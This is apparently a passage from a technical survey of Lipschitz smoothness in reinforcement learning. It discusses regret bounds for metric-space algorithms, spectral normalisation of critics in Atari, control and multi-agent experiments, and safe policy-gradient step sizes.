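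Derivative matching has the same problem with images as a Lipschitz constant does. A flickering background dominates s′ − s, so derivative matching fits the policy's slope mostly to changes unrelated to the action. Cheng and colleagues call pixels a poor coordinate system and recommend converting the image into a compact state first.

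## Sample efficiency and stable training

If the action-value function Q is Lipschitz, each sample also bounds the values of nearby states and actions, so an agent can learn from fewer samples. Suppose the agent knows that two actions in a state have values 5 and 3. If Q has Lipschitz constant 2, every action within distance 1 of the worse one has a value of at most 5. None of these can beat the better action, so the agent needn't try them. Theorists have built algorithms on this idea and proved how fast they learn. Most practical work instead normalises a critic network and checks whether the agent reaches a higher return, which doesn't establish whether smoothness caused any gain.

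### Learning on a net of points

*Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Song and Sun, 2019) considers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It assumes that Q*, the Q function of the optimal policy, is Lipschitz in the state and action together, with distances scaled so that the constant is 1. Before learning starts, the algorithm needs a net, which is a finite set of state-action pairs with at least one member within ε of every possible pair. It stores a value estimate and a visit count for each point in the net, and treats every other pair as its nearest net point. The Q* values of a pair and its nearest net point differ by at most ε.

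All value estimates start at H, the highest possible return, and each update adds a bonus that shrinks like 1/√n after n visits. Estimates for rarely visited regions therefore stay high, and the agent keeps trying those regions until it has enough data to correct the estimates.

The usual measure of learning speed is regret, the total return that the agent loses over all episodes compared with the optimal policy. For a net of N points and T steps, Song and Sun prove that regret is at most about

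√(NT) + εT,

if we leave out powers of H and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning N separate values, and the second is the cost of rounding. In d dimensions, N is about ε⁻ᵈ, so a finer net lowers the second term but raises the first. The two are equal at ε = T^(−1/(d+2)), where N = T^(d/(d+2)) and both terms are T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

No algorithm can improve this exponent in the worst case. Suppose all actions are equally good except in one hidden region of width ε, where the average reward is higher by ε. Because rewards are random, detecting this difference takes about 1/ε² tries in each region. There are about ε⁻ᵈ regions, so the search takes about ε^(−(d+2)) steps, and the agent loses ε on nearly every step. For T = ε^(−(d+2)), the total loss is about εT, which is again T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

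An agent that never improves has regret proportional to T, so its exponent is 1. The table shows how quickly the guarantee's exponent approaches 1 as d grows. The last row is for the simulated one-legged hopper, which has 11 state variables and three action variables.

| Dimension d | Exponent | Average loss per step after a million steps | Factor by which T must grow to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
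| 1 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 4,096 |
| 14 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 65,536 |

The table omits the factor H², so the real guarantee is weaker. With episodes of only ten steps, this factor raises the first entry from 0.01 to 1, the largest possible loss.

Removing randomness from the environment barely helps in high dimensions, where most of the difficulty lies in covering the space. For deterministic environments, *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* proves an exponent of d/(d+1), because one visit to each region is enough. This lowers the exponent from 0.67 to 0.5 for d = 1, but only from 0.938 to 0.933 for d = 14.

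If Q* has Lipschitz constant L instead of 1, the net needs (L/ε)ᵈ points, and the number of steps needed for a given average loss grows like Lᵈ. Song and Sun show that L is at most H if small changes in the state and action change the reward and the distribution of the next state only slightly. However, they measure the change in the distribution by a multiple of total variation, so their result does not cover most deterministic robots. With the Wasserstein distance, L can grow exponentially with H. For example, if each step can stretch distances by 10%, the bound on L for a 100-step episode is about 138,000 times the reward's Lipschitz constant.

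### Finer regions where they matter

A uniform net places as many points among bad actions as among good ones. In *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu (2019) instead divide the space during learning, with smaller regions where the agent often goes and where estimated values are high. Values within a region of width r can differ by up to r, and n visits leave a statistical error of about 1/√n. Splitting a region is therefore worthwhile only after about 1/r² visits, which is 100 for r = 0.1 and 10,000 for r = 0.01.

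Using a fine grid only near the best actions can greatly reduce the number of cells. Suppose the state and the action are both numbers between 0 and 1. A uniform grid with spacing 0.01 has 10,000 cells. If the program uses that spacing only for the tenth of actions closest to the best one in each state, and a spacing of 0.1 elsewhere, it needs about 1,000 fine cells and 90 coarse ones.

Sinclair and colleagues prove the same worst-case exponent as Song and Sun, but their algorithm doesn't require choosing the right ε in advance. In simulations of two standard problems, including ambulance positioning, it earned more reward than a uniform net and stored far fewer regions, and its advantage grew as Q became more uneven.

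*Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces* (2020) proves a regret bound that improves when few actions are nearly optimal. The bound replaces d with the zooming dimension, which measures how many small cells are needed to cover the near-optimal state-action pairs. With one state variable and three action variables, d = 4. If Q falls in proportion to the distance from the best action, actions within ε of optimal fit into about one cell of width ε for each cell of states, and the zooming dimension is 1. If Q has a rounded peak, those actions spread over a width of √ε, and the zooming dimension is 2.5. The state variable counts in full in both cases, so the bound improves little for a robot with dozens of sensors.

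The dimension d can also be lower because the robot never uses most of the space. *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2020) points out that if states and actions stay close to a low-dimensional surface, d is about the dimension of that surface, however many sensors the robot has.

### What a smooth network lacks

None of these results apply to a network with a small Lipschitz constant. The algorithms above use L to decide where to explore, and they keep exploring a region until they have visited it enough times. A normalised critic doesn't count visits, and an agent trained with one usually explores by adding random noise to its actions.

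Neural networks also generalise differently from nets. Updating a net changes one stored value, whereas a gradient step on a neural network can change its output across the input space. For example, the critic Q = wx is smooth, but raising its value by 0.1 at x = 1 lowers it by 0.1 at x = −1. Song and Sun see exploration bonuses based on approximate visit counts, which group similar states by hashing, as a closer practical relative of their method.

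The claim that smooth networks need fewer samples rests on experiments. For policies, SR²L supports the claim because it achieved higher returns after a fixed number of steps, though the methods compared were not tuned equally. The most thorough tests have been on critics.

### One normalised layer on 54 games

*Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) applied spectral normalisation to agents that play Atari games. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the screen as input and outputs a value for each action. C51 is a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns instead of their average. Rainbow adds five further improvements to C51, including better exploration and better selection of past experience to replay.

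Gogianu and colleagues normalised only the layer before the output, which has the most weights, and left all other settings unchanged. The table shows scores on 54 games, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 358 | 119 |
| DQN with one normalised layer | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| C51 with one normalised layer | 1,073 | 248 |
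| Rainbow, as published | 855 | 227 |

Normalising a single layer thus brought C51 slightly above Rainbow. Part of that lead comes from this implementation of C51, which had a median of 182 even without normalisation, compared with 147 in the Rainbow publication. The 66-point gain from normalisation is more reliable because the same code produced both scores. A few games with huge scores can dominate the mean, but normalisation lowered the score on only 3 games for DQN and 11 for C51.

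Normalising one layer doesn't limit the network's Lipschitz constant, because the weights in other layers can grow to compensate. When Gogianu and colleagues normalised most or all of the layers, the agents learned badly. They explain that the true Q-function of these games is not smooth. In Pong, for instance, the same paddle movement can be harmless at one moment and lose the point a few frames later. Raising the limit on every layer restored good performance, which suggests the original limit was too tight.

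### Smoother function or better steps

Spectral normalisation changes both the function the network computes and the steps taken in training. If the gain comes from the smoother function, agents with flatter critics should score higher, and other methods of flattening the critic should help too. If it comes from the changed steps, changing the steps alone should produce the gain, and the gain should depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps.

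Gogianu and colleagues tested these predictions on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games that need much less computation. They trained 2,400 DQN agents with 12 network sizes on four games, and measured the largest gradient of Q with respect to the state over 100,000 steps of play. Agents with flatter critics tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only −0.13 to −0.20 on three games and −0.45 on Space Invaders. In networks with more than three layers, the best agents with normalised critics scored higher than ordinary ones, even though their critics were about as steep. Penalising the critic's gradient, which targets smoothness directly, made no difference at best and usually lowered the score, even after careful tuning.

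For the other account, they worked out what normalisation does to the gradients. Let ρ be the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix. If we divide the matrix by ρ, and also divide that layer's bias and all later biases by ρ, the whole output is divided by ρ, because relu(z/ρ) = relu(z)/ρ. Normalisation is therefore almost the same as scaling the output. It also divides the gradients with respect to the weights by ρ, apart from a change in the loss. This led to three substitutes for normalisation:

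- DivOut divides the network's output by ρ.
- DivGrad leaves the network alone and divides its gradients by ρ before they reach the optimiser.
- MulEps leaves the network and its gradients alone and changes one constant in the optimiser.

If several layers are involved, ρ is the product of their spectral norms.

MulEps depends on how the optimiser Adam works. Adam keeps a running average v of each weight's gradient and a running average s of its square, and changes the weight by

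η v / (√s + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is now a small constant that avoids division by zero. Dividing all gradients by ρ divides both v and √s by ρ, so the step becomes η v / (√s + ρε). If ε were zero, the division would have no effect. With the paper's ε of about 0.0003, raising ρ from 1 to 10 shrinks the step by only 3% for a weight whose gradient is steadily 0.1, but by about 90% for one whose gradient is 0.00001. Adam normally gives weights with tiny gradients almost the same step as others. A larger ε weakens this effect, and since ρ grows during training, normalisation weakens it gradually.

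On MinAtar, the three substitutes for spectral normalisation, DivGrad, MulEps and DivOut, recovered most of its gain and sometimes exceeded it. DivGrad and MulEps do not limit the slope of the network. Both worked when they used the spectral norms of all hidden layers, where normalisation failed. DivOut, which unlike the other two changes the network's function, failed in the same cases as normalisation.

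Normalisation helped DQN much less with RMSprop, an older optimiser, than with Adam. On the 54 Atari games, it raised the median score from 103 to 105 with RMSprop and from 119 to 178 with Adam. The smoothness account doesn't predict this difference.

These results are strong evidence that better-scaled steps are enough to produce most of the gain on MinAtar. They are weaker evidence about the headline result, because the substitutes were tested with DQN on simple games, not with C51 on Atari. Better steps could also make critics flatter, which could be tested by measuring the slopes of the DivGrad critics. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, also concludes that changes to the optimiser can recover the gain, but she co-wrote the 2021 study, so this is not independent confirmation.

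Normalisation is still useful in practice under this account. In a sweep of about 14,000 agents, it almost never lowered the score, and it allowed a much wider range of values for Adam's η and ε. It may therefore help more when Adam has not been carefully tuned.

### Deeper actors and critics

In actor-critic methods such as DDPG and SAC, the two accounts overlap because the actor's training step depends on the slope of the critic, Q, with respect to the action. The actor's gradient is this slope multiplied by the derivative of the action with respect to the actor's weights. If a critic has eight layers and each doubles a small change in its input, the slope is 256, and it rises further as the weights grow. With normalised layers, the slope is at most 1.

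Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, used this argument to explain why large networks often fail in reinforcement learning. They trained agents to control simulated robots from camera images and replaced the usual small networks with deeper ones based on the feedforward part of a transformer. On many tasks, the deeper networks learned slowly or not at all.

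Bjorck and colleagues concluded that training with the larger critic had become unstable. On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, the critic's training loss rose dramatically, and the gradients of both the actor and the critic grew and spiked. Overfitting to a small amount of data, the obvious explanation, should have lowered that loss. They normalised every linear layer in both networks except the first and last.

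The table shows average returns for a DDPG agent over ten training runs, each with 500,000 frames.

| Task | Small network | Deep network | Deep network, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walking on two legs | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Balancing a pole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Standing on one leg | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reaching a target | 756 | 77 | 802 |

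With a SAC agent, the deep normalised network had a higher average return than the small ordinary one on all 15 tasks. The overall average rose from 641 to 782 for the same number of samples, though results on several tasks varied widely between runs. Normalisation also helped ordinary networks with four hidden layers, so the benefit isn't limited to the transformer design.

It is less certain that the normalised critics were smooth. Each block of the network adds its input to the output of a branch, and the branch starts with layer normalisation, which divides the features by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the branch can enlarge a change in its input tenfold and the block elevenfold, even with normalised matrices. Four blocks then have a bound of 11⁴, or 14,641, and the first and last layers have no limit on how much they can enlarge a change. Bjorck and colleagues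 tracked the size of the training gradients but did not report the critic's Lipschitz constant. One could separate the two accounts by rescaling the slope of Q passed to the actor while leaving the critic unchanged.

### Teams and rare rewards

Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022), in *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested spectrally normalised critics where rewards are rare, using a version of PPO in which a team of agents shares one critic. In StarCraft II battles, they removed the usual rewards for damaging opponents and kept only those for deaths, victory and defeat. They normalised the middle layer, the last layer or all layers of a three-layer critic.

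On two open maps, all three versions won more battles than the ordinary agent, and normalising the last layer worked best. On a map with a narrow passage, the two versions with a normalised last layer did worse than the third version and the ordinary agent. Mehta and colleagues explain that positions near the passage can differ sharply in value, and a smooth critic can't represent such differences. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the layout of the map. Only the two versions with a normalised last layer also rescaled the returns used to train the critic, which could account for both their better results on the open maps and their worse results on the map with the passage.

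The critic's gradients suggest that normalisation helps for more than one reason. On the map with the passage, they exploded without normalisation and stayed stable with it. On one of the open maps they were stable either way, but normalisation still raised the win rate, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to better-scaled steps. The explanation of Bjorck and colleagues can't apply here, because PPO doesn't pass gradients through the critic to the actor. In a simulated warehouse, where a single robot can do the job, normalisation made learning slightly faster but didn't change the final results. Each result is an average of only four training runs.

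### Normalised critics since 2025

Later designs make critics easier to train, with no claim that the critics are smooth. SimbaV2, which Hojoon Lee and colleagues introduced in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rescales weight vectors to length 1 after every update and keeps feature vectors at a fixed length. It also scales rewards and uses a critic that predicts a distribution of returns. Trained with SAC, it reached state-of-the-art results on 57 control tasks and kept improving as the networks grew.

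Requiring each weight vector to have length 1 is a much weaker constraint than requiring the matrix to have a spectral norm of 1. For example, a matrix whose 512 rows are all the same unit vector has a spectral norm of √512, or about 22.6. The study attributes its gains to stable optimisation. It tracks the sizes of weights, features and gradients but not the critic's Lipschitz constant, so it can't show whether the better agents had smoother critics.

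Spectral normalisation itself doesn't always help the critic, as its failure in the PAVE tests showed.

### Learned rewards

A Lipschitz constraint has a more direct effect on a reward function that the agent learns. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network learns to distinguish an expert's states and actions from the agent's, and its output is the agent's reward. A discriminator that separates the two perfectly can return 1 for the expert's behaviour and 0 for everything else, so the agent gets no signal about how to improve. If the discriminator has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and returns 1 for the expert's behaviour, the reward at distance 0.2 from that behaviour is at least 0.6.

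Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied generative adversarial imitation learning with agents that learn from stored experience. They found that it performed well only if the learned reward was locally Lipschitz, a condition they enforced with a gradient penalty on the discriminator. They also proved bounds on the local Lipschitz constant of the resulting value function.

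Lowering the reward's Lipschitz constant changes the problem the agent solves and its true value function, whereas smoothing the critic does not. The bound derived earlier on the value function's Lipschitz constant falls by the same factor. This gives the critic an easier target, which is a plausible reason why learning becomes more stable. However, the penalty also changes the discriminator's training steps, so the doubt about critics in Atari games applies here too. The title's claim applies only to this kind of imitation learning, not to tasks with a fixed reward.

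### Safe step sizes

Training can also waste samples by taking steps that make the policy worse. Pirotta and colleagues prevent this with the safe step sizes mentioned earlier, which depend on smoothness in the policy's parameters rather than in its input. If the gradient g of the return has Lipschitz constant M in the parameters, a step of αg changes the return by at least

α‖g‖² − ½Mα²‖g‖².

The first term is the gain the gradient predicts, and the second is the largest loss that curvature can cause. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = 1/M, where it is ‖g‖²/(2M). With M = 50 and ‖g‖ = 2, for example, the best step size is 0.02 and the return rises by at least 0.04. Any α below 2/M guarantees some improvement. Pirotta and colleagues also calculate a separate constant for each parameter, which gives a guarantee at least as good.

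The policy's slope in the state also affects M, because it limits how far the trajectories of two slightly different policies can drift apart. Like that of Chapman and colleagues, the proof requires γL(1 + L_π) < 1, where L and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. With γ = 0.9, L = 0.5, L_π = 1 and all other constants set to 1, the formulas give M = 3,000. Halving L_π lowers M to about 780 and makes the proven safe step nearly four times as long. This is one of the few results in which a flatter policy provably allows faster training, but it only compares bounds under a restrictive condition.

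The guarantee also assumes that the gradient is exact. A gradient estimated from a few episodes can point in a direction that lowers the return, whatever the step size.
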